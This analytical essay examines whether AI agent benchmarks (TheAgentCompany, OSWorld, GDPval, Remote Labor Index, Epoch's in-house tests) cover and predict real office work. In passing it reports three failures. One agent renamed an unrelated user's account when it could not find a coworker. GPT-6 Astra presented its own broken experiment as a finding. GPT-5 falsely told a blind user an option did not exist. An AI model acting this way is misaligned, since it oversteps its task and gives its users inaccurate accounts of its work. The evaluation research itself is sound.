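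Coverage also depends on how generously someone matches tasks to categories. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) maps 452 public benchmarks onto the same 41 work activities and finds tests for only 24 of them. The other 17 are physical or managerial. Some of the matches behind the 24 are loose. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, counts towards "assisting and caring for others", and the bar exam counts towards "developing objectives and strategies".

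Wang and colleagues distinguish relevance from representativeness. A task can belong to a job family but leave out most of what makes the work difficult. In their sample, 27.0% of tasks involved only one work activity.

### Where the tasks are concentrated

Most of the benchmark tasks are in computing and mathematics, which Wang and colleagues say accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the tasks, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and legal work for 0.3%, or roughly 60 examples. (The percentages are of 19,179 examples, more than the 10,288 tasks sampled, probably because a task can count towards several job families.)

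Physical labour doesn't explain these gaps. The researchers estimate that management work is 88% digital, architecture and engineering 71%, and legal work 70%. But these estimates come from a language model that had to label every O\*NET task as either digital or physical. Meetings and negotiations fit neither label well, and the model may have labelled many of them digital, so the 88% estimate doesn't mean that a manager could do 88% of the job in a browser.

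Wang and colleagues found a similar concentration among work activities. Benchmarks emphasise getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment in the paper's importance-weighted figures. The average share across the 41 activities listed is 2.4%, so neither is unusually small. The more serious problem is that benchmarks contain very little interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs.

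These totals combine all 43 benchmarks, several of which test only programming. They describe what the field as a whole measures, but not how tasks are distributed within WorkArena or any other browser benchmark.

### Tasks that are easy to check

Wang and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to convenience. Designers favour work with clear instructions and results that are easy to verify. A program can check whether software passes its tests, but not whether a manager was right to cancel a project.

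Benchmarks' preference for tasks that a program can check probably makes estimates of automation too high. Developers can train models on these tasks by trial and error, so agents are likely to improve fastest on the work that benchmarks favour. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this. Agents did better on its software engineering tasks than on its administrative and financial ones, although many people would find the engineering harder. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on coding, and that models have plenty of public code to learn from but very few private company records.

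Work that is hard for a program to check is probably also slow for an employee to review, so an employer would gain less from automating it.

Omitting tasks can also make benchmark scores understate what agents can do. Brainstorming, for example, is hard to grade, but language models may be good at it. Some designers also leave out easy work. OSWorld 2.0 accepted only long workflows, although office work also includes many two-minute jobs. Overall, the scores probably overstate what agents can do, but the size of the bias is unknown because measuring it would require results on the omitted work.

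### Coverage measured in wages

*OSWorld 2.0* estimates the economic value of the work its tasks represent. It assigns each task to one group of occupations, using rules written with help from GPT-5.5 and based on keywords, software and typical activities. It then uses each group's wage bill, the combined pay of its workers, as a rough measure of economic value. Document preparation accounts for 23.8% of the total, software and databases for 17.8%, and finance and operations analysis for 16.3%.

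These three categories make up about 58% of the value attached to the benchmark's tasks. That value is based on wages, which pay for everything workers do, including meetings and phone calls, so a handful of document tasks can represent the pay of a very large workforce. A perfect score therefore would not show that an agent could do 58% of the work in the economy, or even in those occupations.

The result also depends heavily on the weights. By number of tasks, research, education and creative production make up more than 40% of the benchmark. Some assignments of tasks to occupations are uncertain, since people in many occupations rename files and format documents. These weak matches carry a low-confidence label, but the label doesn't change the economic weights.

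### Before and after the task

A browser task usually starts with an instruction and ends when the agent stops, whereas an employee may first have to work out what needs doing and may remain responsible for the result long afterwards.

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could identify tasks without being told what to do. It simulated six months at an organisation and gave each agent access to an employee's mail, chats, calendar and files. The agent had to list the employee's outstanding tasks, ignoring requests that someone had already answered or that belonged to a colleague. It then tried to complete each task it had correctly identified, using software tools instead of a browser.

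Across 120 tasks, 17 models averaged between 0.23 and 0.70 out of 1, with tasks the agent never found scored as zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed half of the tasks. Mid-ranked models found most tasks but often stopped before doing them, and the strongest models failed mainly while carrying them out. Models that made fewer mistakes when listing tasks were not consistently better at doing them, so a benchmark in which tasks are given to the agent doesn't measure how well it would find the work.

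Even this test leaves out much of the judgement involved in the work. The tasks came from requests in the employee's messages and records, and an automatic check made sure each request stated what the correct outcome depended on. The agents did not have to decide whether a project was worth doing. *CEO-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing such judgement by putting an agent in charge of a simulated business, where research takes days or weeks and customers may leave long after a bad decision. Such a simulation can score management decisions, but only according to its designers' assumptions about how customers behave.

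Negotiation raises a similar problem. A supplier played by a language model may agree to a discount because its instructions make it agreeable, whereas a real supplier has to cover its costs and has other customers.

The survey *Work Agents* separates work that ends on delivery from responsibilities that continue through approvals, feedback and later events. On AndroidWorld, a test of phone agents, a messaging task is complete once the message appears in the phone's database. By contrast, someone who orders laptops for a new office is still responsible if the laptops arrive late or with the wrong keyboards.

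*ClawMark* (2026) uses tasks that span several days, in settings such as insurance, law and human resources. Claude Opus 4.6 earned a weighted score of 74.6 out of 100 but fully completed only 20.0% of the tasks.

### TheAgentCompany and its simulated coworkers

TheAgentCompany was an early attempt to include coworkers in a benchmark. Its 175 tasks take place in a fictional software startup with a code repository, file store, project planner and chat service. A language model plays the coworkers, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. Some tasks require information that only a coworker can provide.

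Xu and colleagues used O\*NET to choose the setting. They multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by its median salary to find the most valuable occupations, then excluded those that require extensive physical work, such as nursing. They chose a software company as the setting, which let them combine programming with management, finance and administration. They chose the individual tasks less systematically, drawing on O\*NET's lists, their own experience and suggestions from language models. Building the tasks took about 3,000 hours, or 17 hours each.

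In the 2025 results, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. Its score with partial credit was 39.3%, but half of that score depends on full completion:

partial score = ½ × share of points earned + ½ × full completion

It therefore earned about 48% of the available points (2 × 39.3 − 30.3).

Some failures involved contacting coworkers. In one task, a coworker named Alex told the agent to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi next, but the agent treated the task as finished and never contacted her. Another agent couldn't find the person it needed to ask, so it changed a different user's name to that person's.

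Later agents did better, but the set-up affected their scores as much as the model did. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) adapted the tasks for agents that use software tools. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed set of tools with a command line.

| Test | Model and set-up | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 results | Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser and code | 30.3% |
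| Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, October 2025 | GPT-5, browser and code | 40.0% |
| Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, given the right tools for each task | 48.0% |
| Mak and colleagues, September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, fixed set of tools | 24.1% |
| Mak and colleagues, September 2026 | GPT-5.5, command line | 47.7% |
| Mak and colleagues, September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, command line | 50.6% |

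Opus 4.8 completed twice as many tasks with a command line as with the fixed tools. The scores in the table don't form a clean trend over time, and models released since then would probably score higher.

Mak and colleagues also had to fix the simulated coworkers, which missed messages, ended conversations too early and relied on outdated information. These faults may have caused some of the failures in earlier tests. Real colleagues miss messages too, but an employee can follow up with them in person.

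The simulated company is also less continuous than a real one. As Hua and Lian point out, each task creates or resets its own environment, so an agent's earlier work never affects its later tasks.

### One occupation, task by task

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports benchmark scores by occupation. For purchasing coordinators, the score is 0.83 on 117 test items. These items cover only one of the ten work activities relevant to the occupation, so the score doesn't show that AI could do most of the job. If all ten activities matter equally and the scores for the other nine are unknown, the average across the job could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.98.

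Breaking the job into tasks shows what such a score leaves out. The hours below are invented, but the tasks are typical of purchasing work.

| Task | Hours per week | Do browser benchmarks have similar tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Enter and update purchase orders | 8 | Yes |
| Compare suppliers' bills with orders | 6 | Yes |
| Track deliveries and update price lists | 6 | Yes |
| Find out what each department really needs | 6 | Rarely |
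| Negotiate prices and delivery dates | 6 | Rarely |
| Resolve late or incorrect deliveries | 5 | Rarely |
| Inspect goods and approve payments | 3 | Rarely |

Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of the work in the first three rows, which takes the coordinator 20 hours a week. Suppose also that reviewing the agent's output takes a fifth as long as doing the work, and that the coordinator catches every failure and redoes it. The coordinator would then spend six hours a week on these tasks, four on review and two on redoing failed work. The agent would save 14 hours, or 35% of the coordinator's workload.

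Raising the success rate to 100% would save only two more hours, because most of the remaining work is in tasks the benchmark doesn't include.

The tasks also depend on each other. A coordinator who enters orders every day may notice that one supplier's prices keep rising, and use this in the next negotiation. If an agent enters the orders, the coordinator may need extra time to learn the same thing. Adding up the hours saved on separate tasks would leave out this extra time.

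O\*NET alone can't supply the missing numbers. It rates how important each task is to an occupation, but an important task may take only ten minutes a month.

### Testing part of a job

Xu and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to judge whether a particular job is at risk of full automation, but they argue that it can help show which tasks within jobs agents could speed up or take over. This is a good reply to the complaint that benchmarks cover too little, because someone who wants to automate one task doesn't need a test of the whole occupation.

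A company that wants to automate one kind of task often learns more from a narrow test than from a broad one. If an agent succeeds at 80 of 100 catalogue orders, the standard error of its success rate is four percentage points. A benchmark with one task in each of 100 categories would have much higher coverage, but the company would learn almost nothing about catalogue orders from the single task in that category.

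The reply holds only if the company can separate the task from the rest of the job. Entering a purchase order is easy to hand over when the item, price and supplier are settled, but not when the person entering it is still negotiating. The reply also doesn't justify claims about office work as a whole, because weighting the results can't make up for a category of work that nobody has tested.

Partial automation can still eliminate jobs. If a company employed three purchasing coordinators for 40 hours a week each and an agent saved each of them 14 hours, 78 hours of work would remain. Two people could do that in 39 hours each, even though the agent couldn't do any one coordinator's whole job. The company might instead keep all three and have them negotiate with more suppliers.

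## Results on real work compared with benchmark scores

The seventh premise in the argument from scores to automation is that benchmark scores predict results on real work. Testing it requires a separate measure of success at work, which psychologists call the criterion, and scores for the same agents on both the benchmark and that measure.

### Choosing the outside measure

One possible criterion is whether a client accepts the work. Its advantage is that money depends on it, but a client may accept a report without noticing a wrong figure, or reject a good design as a matter of taste. Acceptance is also hard to measure for agents, because researchers rarely sell agents' work to clients who don't know an agent did it. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a compromise by the freelance platform Upwork. Upwork took 322 jobs that clients had posted and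 that freelancers had completed to the clients' satisfaction. Expert freelancers then wrote between 5 and 20 acceptance criteria for each job and labeled each criterion critical, important, optional or pitfall. The jobs and the clients' approval of the human work are real, but the agents' work is judged against these criteria instead of by the clients.

An employer's standard for its own staff is another candidate. It covers everything the employer cares about, but it varies between employers, and two managers in the same firm may apply it differently.

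Time saved is closer to what a company pays for. But an agent that completes only a minority of its tasks can save time if its work is quick to review, so it can do well on this measure and still fail the employer's standard. Continued use reflects quality, price and trust together, but people also keep using software out of habit or because a manager requires it.

These measures can give different results for the same piece of work. Suppose an agent drafts a market report with one wrong figure, which takes an employee ten minutes to find and fix. The draft fails the employer's standard, saves several hours, and would satisfy a client who didn't check the figure. A benchmark score could therefore predict one of these outcomes well and another badly.

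### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Anson Ho proposes choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and repeatedly checking how well AI does them. He tried this with tasks from his own job, and the AI failed all of them.

In October 2026, Epoch published a larger version, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

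Epoch graded the results against rubrics that listed the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye would have rejected or sent back every one of these results from an employee.

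Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a cluttered graph, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

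Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean Epoch is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. The models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

The score also leaves out a basic chart-making task. Hong and colleagues removed it because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they had kept it as a twelfth task and Fable 5.1 had earned full marks, the model's average would have risen from 65% to about 68% and, more importantly, the number of tasks it could take over would have risen from none to one. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will always show agents falling short, however much work they have taken over.

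Newer models have not changed the overall conclusion. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models' attempts at real Epoch tasks. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability that combines many benchmarks.

These results are strong evidence that even the best models could not replace Epoch's staff in late 2026, but weaker evidence about other workplaces. Epoch publishes original research under its own name, so it has good reason to judge work strictly. Eleven tasks are also too few to compare models precisely. If we guess that a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, its average has a standard error of about six points (20/√11).

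### Freelance projects and professional deliverables

Two larger tests also compare AI's work with that of paid professionals. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. For OpenAI's GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Brand and Burnham compared the tests' designs and best scores in February 2026 in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

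| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 |
| Source of tasks | Completed freelance projects | Experts in 44 occupations |
| Typical output | Animations, 3D models, audio, web design | Text, spreadsheets and other office files |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| What the judges decide | Whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's | Whether the AI's work or the expert's is better, or whether they tie |
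| Best score, February 2026 | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

In one Remote Labor Index project, the agent receives photographs of earbuds and must make a 3D model and five animations of the product's features. The freelancer who did the project reported spending 60 hours on it. In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote in Excel from a client's request and a price list, and look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online.

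Scores on both tests have risen quickly. In the first Remote Labor Index results, from autumn 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety has since reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In the first GDPval results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. A few months later, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% and tied another 14%.

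Neither test has a natural ceiling of 100%, because people would not reach it either. Suppose two equally skilled experts did the same GDPval tasks, and the judges called 14% of the comparisons ties. Each expert would win half of the rest, so each would match or beat the other 57% of the time:

0.14 + (1 − 0.14) / 2 = 0.57

GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% is well above that level. On the Remote Labor Index, a second freelancer as good as the first would presumably also score above 50% but below 100%. Fable 5's 15.8% is still far below human performance, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with 100% would imply.

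### Why the two tests give such different pictures

A gap between 4% and 74% in the same month may seem to show that one of the tests is wrong. The judges' task can't explain much of it, since both tests ask experts to compare an AI's work with a professional's. The length of the projects explains some of it. If an agent had the same chance of going wrong in each hour's worth of human work, a 74% success rate on seven-hour tasks would imply the following rate on 29-hour tasks:

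0.74^(29/7) ≈ 0.29

This estimate is crude, and the two best scores come from different AI models. But it suggests that length alone would lower the score to about 29%, so something else must account for the rest of the drop.

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval probably give different results mainly because they test different kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, which favours video, design and music. AI models have been weaker at such work than at writing and analysis. GDPval consists mostly of tasks that involve doing research and producing documents, which suit language models.

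The tools also put agents at a disadvantage on the Remote Labor Index. At first, agents had only one hour per project, and much of the relevant software was not installed. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on the Linux system that one harness used, so agents had to use less capable substitutes. Another harness steered them towards the video generator Veo 3, which has trouble rendering text. The developers later extended the time limit and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, so poor tools can't have been the only problem.

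GDPval's scores may be somewhat too high. About 5% of its tasks, such as forecasting the energy market for the first half of 2025, assume a date that has since passed, so an agent with web access can look up what happened. Judges may also prefer a document that looks professional to one that a paying customer would find more useful. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how the judges make their comparisons.

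In both tests, the agent gets a complete brief and the necessary files but cannot ask the client questions. A designer would normally show the client a draft of the earbud animation before spending another 40 hours on it. Brand and Burnham conclude that agents that improve on such tests should also become more useful as assistants for separate tasks, but not as replacements for employees.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to how GDPval chooses fields by their share of the economy. They argue that many ordinary tasks cannot justify the price of a top model, so a test of such models should concentrate on the fields where they would be worth the most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law, but not government or real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite poor results in software engineering.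 Choosing fields this way makes sense for tracking the best models, but it would be a bad basis for estimating how much office work AI could take over.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are imperfect criteria for browser agents. An agent can prepare the medical equipment quote without clicking through any business software. A browser benchmark could therefore accurately predict success at updating customer records but correlate poorly with GDPval.

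### Three weeks of everyday use

In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had eight blind people use a computer-use agent for three weeks on their own computers and for their own purposes. Blind people usually work with a screen reader, which reads the screen's contents aloud or sends them to a braille display. Finding a button this way can be slow because many programs assume users can see the layout. An agent that found the button for them could be especially valuable.

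The participants typed whatever they wanted done, and the agent, based on GPT-5, tried to do it. They issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, most often Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. Many were short requests, such as to insert a table or change a font. Kodandaram and colleagues later reset each task and ran the same commands with four other models. Four people worked out the steps each command required and then judged every attempt. They agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

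| Model | Commands fully completed | Commands partly completed | Steps done in partly completed commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 48.5% | 34.1% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 60.6% |
| UI-TARS | 39.8% | 34.2% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.9% | 33.3% | 53.0% |

Partial credit would raise the agent's score considerably here, as it does on SaaS-Bench. If each partly completed command counted for the share of steps done, and failures counted for nothing, GPT-5 would score about 76% (0.525 + 0.343 × 0.683). But a blind user whose document has the right font in the wrong size has to find the mistake before correcting it, which may take longer than issuing the command.

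GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The two also ran under different conditions, GPT-5 during the participants' daily work and Claude afterwards in freshly opened programs.

Kodandaram and colleagues give a 95% interval of 49.8% to 55.3% for GPT-5's success rate. This treats the commands as 1,258 independent trials, although they came from only eight people, who each had their own habits and documents. Statisticians allow for such clustering by multiplying the variance by

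1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of commands per person and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same person. With about 157 commands each and a ρ of 0.05, which is only a guess, the variance would be almost nine times as large. The interval would then run from about 44% to 61%. The study is a good source of evidence about how agents fail, but it can't give a precise success rate for blind users in general.

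The most common failures involved finding the right control. In about a quarter of its failed attempts, GPT-5 tried to use a control that did not exist or was somewhere else, such as by looking for Word's password protection under the wrong tab. In about a fifth, it missed an option that was one menu deeper. It could set narrow margins in Word, which appear in a list, but when a user asked for custom margins, it reported that there was no such option. Other attempts failed at the last step. In one, an agent chose PDF as the file format but never clicked Save.

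GPT-5 also relied on what it had learned about other programs. Some commands that worked in Word failed in OneNote because the agent followed the steps for Word. A benchmark that tests agents in only one word processor would not reveal this problem.

The success rate covers only the commands that people chose to give. In interviews, some participants said they had avoided commands involving banking, passwords and personal documents. Some had also stopped asking for certain kinds of help after repeated failures. For example, after trouble with advanced formatting in Word, they didn't try similar edits in OneNote. When people stop asking for what an agent can't do, its success rate can rise even if the agent never improves. Anyone who treats continued use as a criterion should also record which tasks people gave up on.

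Besides having their commands completed, several participants wanted the agent to explain an unfamiliar screen, help them when they were stuck, or teach them the steps so that they could manage alone next time. One said, "I may not want it to do the whole task for me." GPT-5 may be considerably better at giving this kind of help than at completing commands itself. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) tested a system in which GPT-5 guides screen-reader users instead of acting for them. On 45 tasks from the benchmark Windows Agent Arena, its guidance led to success 96.6% of the time, although 25 tasks required further rounds of help. These tasks differed from the participants' commands, so the two success rates are not directly comparable. But an agent that is unreliable on its own may still be a useful guide, and a completion score would not measure that.

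The participants used desktop programs, not web applications, so the study is only indirect evidence about browser agents. Kodandaram and colleagues note that web pages add difficulties, such as content that appears only after scrolling. Business programs in a browser may therefore be harder for an agent than Word, although they may also have simpler menus.

### Models with scores on both kinds of test

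A direct test of criterion validity would run the same agents on a browser benchmark and a set of real tasks, then calculate the correlation between the results. None of these studies did that. Separate results can be combined into a small comparison, but they can establish little.

| Model | Browser or computer-use benchmark | Real-work test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OSWorld: about 58% of single attempts | Blind users' commands: 52.5% completed |
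| GPT-5 | OSWorld: about 58% of single attempts | Remote Labor Index: 1.7% of projects |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SaaS-Bench: 43.2% of points, 1.9% of tasks | Remote Labor Index: 4% of projects |
| Claude Fable 5 | OSWorld-Verified: 86.0% of tasks | Remote Labor Index: 15.8% of projects |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.1: 79.5% partial credit | Epoch, October: 65% of requirements |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | OSWorld 2.1: 83.5% partial credit | Epoch, October: 65% of requirements |
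| Claude Fable 5.2 | OSWorld 2.1: 89.3% partial credit | Epoch, November: standard not met |

(GPT-5's score on the Remote Labor Index comes from a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues.)

The two GPT-5 rows show the problem with treating a benchmark score as a success rate on real work. The OSWorld score is close to the success rate on blind users' commands but more than 30 times the success rate on freelance projects. The agreement with the blind users' results may be partly a coincidence, but it is plausible because both involve fairly short tasks in ordinary programs, such as a two-minute spreadsheet task or a request to insert a table. Freelance projects, which can involve a week of animation, are much less similar to OSWorld tasks.

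Fable 5.2's scores show the same spread on harder tests. It scored high on OSWorld 2.1 and passed about half of AutomationBench's workflows. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that it completed 69.6% of the nine-hour workdays in another simulation, where 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. Epoch could not have learned from any of these three scores whether Fable 5.2 could do Epoch's work, although someone who saw only these results might expect it to be a competent but unreliable office worker.

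Rankings agree somewhat better, but mostly because newer models tend to do better on almost everything. Fable 5 did better than GPT-5 on both a version of OSWorld and the Remote Labor Index, but it is also much newer. A list of models from several years would produce a high correlation between nearly any two tests of AI progress, even otherwise unrelated ones. For a company choosing among current products, the relevant correlation is among models available at the same time.

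Only two models in the table, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, have scores on the same pair of tests. Fable 5.1 led by four points on OSWorld 2.1, Astra led by ten on AutomationBench, and they tied on Epoch's tasks. The two benchmarks therefore rank the models in opposite orders, and Epoch's result supports neither ranking. With only 11 tasks, Epoch's test was also too small to detect a real difference of four points.

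The number of models that a proper study would need depends on the strength of the correlation r. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is

n = 3 + (2.8 / artanh(r))²

| True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.33 (as for work samples and human job performance) | 70 |

Nobody is likely to test seventy models on real work, and models from one developer are too similar to count as fully independent. Researchers could feasibly test ten, which would be enough to find out whether the correlation is very strong. They could also compare tasks instead of models. If a company's agent succeeds on 90% of a benchmark's invoice tasks and 40% of its scheduling tasks, the company could check whether the agent's success rates are similar on its own invoices and calendars. The company would learn more from testing that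 agent on 30 kinds of task than from a study of 30 agents it won't buy.

Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model configurations on simulated routine business tasks, such as extracting sales totals from a database. The software changed the values and files each time so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. Rankings on well-known benchmarks were a poor guide to performance on these tasks, and newer versions of the Llama and Qwen models did not always beat older ones. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which developed the new benchmark, and most of the models tested were open-weight and from 2025 or earlier. The result is a reason to doubt that scores on one benchmark can stand in for scores on another, but because the tasks were simulated, it does not show which scores, if either, predict success in a real company.

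### Two explanations for the gap

Agents could score lower on real work because benchmarks favour clear, easily checked tasks and so exaggerate their ability. The survey *Work Agents* uses "openness" to mean how much an agent has to discover for itself, including which files matter and what rules apply. A test with low openness could measure an agent's skill accurately and still be a poor guide to how it would handle a vague request.

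Agents could also do badly on real work because of problems that employers could fix. They may lack the right software, background information or permission to ask questions, or the standard for judging their work may be higher than the task requires. If so, a high benchmark score would be an early sign of what agents will do once companies learn to use them properly.

Several of Epoch's results favour the first explanation. The models had the context a new employee would have, and Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of the house style when it made its cluttered graph. GPT-6 Astra could have realised without knowing more about Epoch that an experiment in which 22% of the runs gave no answer was badly set up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch test, in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent one that they had never seen. The best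 attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, even though the agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

It is also hard to blame the blind users' set-up for their experience. The agent reported that there was no option for custom margins, but the option existed in a program the agent had permission to use. Programming the agent to look in every submenu would make up for a weakness in the agent, not a lack of access.

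Other evidence supports the second explanation. The agents in Epoch's test had one attempt and no feedback from a manager. An employee's first draft often needs corrections too, and most employers would consider that normal supervision, not failure. On the Remote Labor Index, agents worked without the programs that freelancers use. Paul Roetzer, quoted by Marketing AI Institute, thinks general-purpose agents are the wrong measure because developers are training specialised ones. He guesses that OpenAI's work on investment banking is far ahead of the 2.5% first reported for freelance projects. Even if he is right, a specialised agent's success would not show that general benchmark scores had predicted it.

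Both explanations can be partly right, and the balance between them may differ by task. The management professor Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, considers it close to matching most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but well short of them in some areas (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He also notes that most jobs involve more than using a computer. His impression is compatible with Epoch's findings, because a model can do expert work on most parts of a task and still fail the employer's standard because of one bad decision.

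Epoch began to automate basic chart-making soon after a model reached the required standard, so organisational factors did not delay adoption for long in that case. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks as models reach the required quality. They suggest that this threshold helps explain why AI's economic impact has grown more slowly than its benchmark scores.

To separate the explanations, researchers could give the same models the same real tasks twice, first with an ordinary brief, then with better software, more background and one round of comments from a manager. Poor deployment would account for much of the gap if most results then met the employer's standard, but not if the models still misread their own experiments. Epoch already has the tasks and the rubrics, so the main additional requirement would be the managers' time. The researchers should record that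 time, because spending an hour commenting on a two-hour task would cancel much of the time saved by using an agent.
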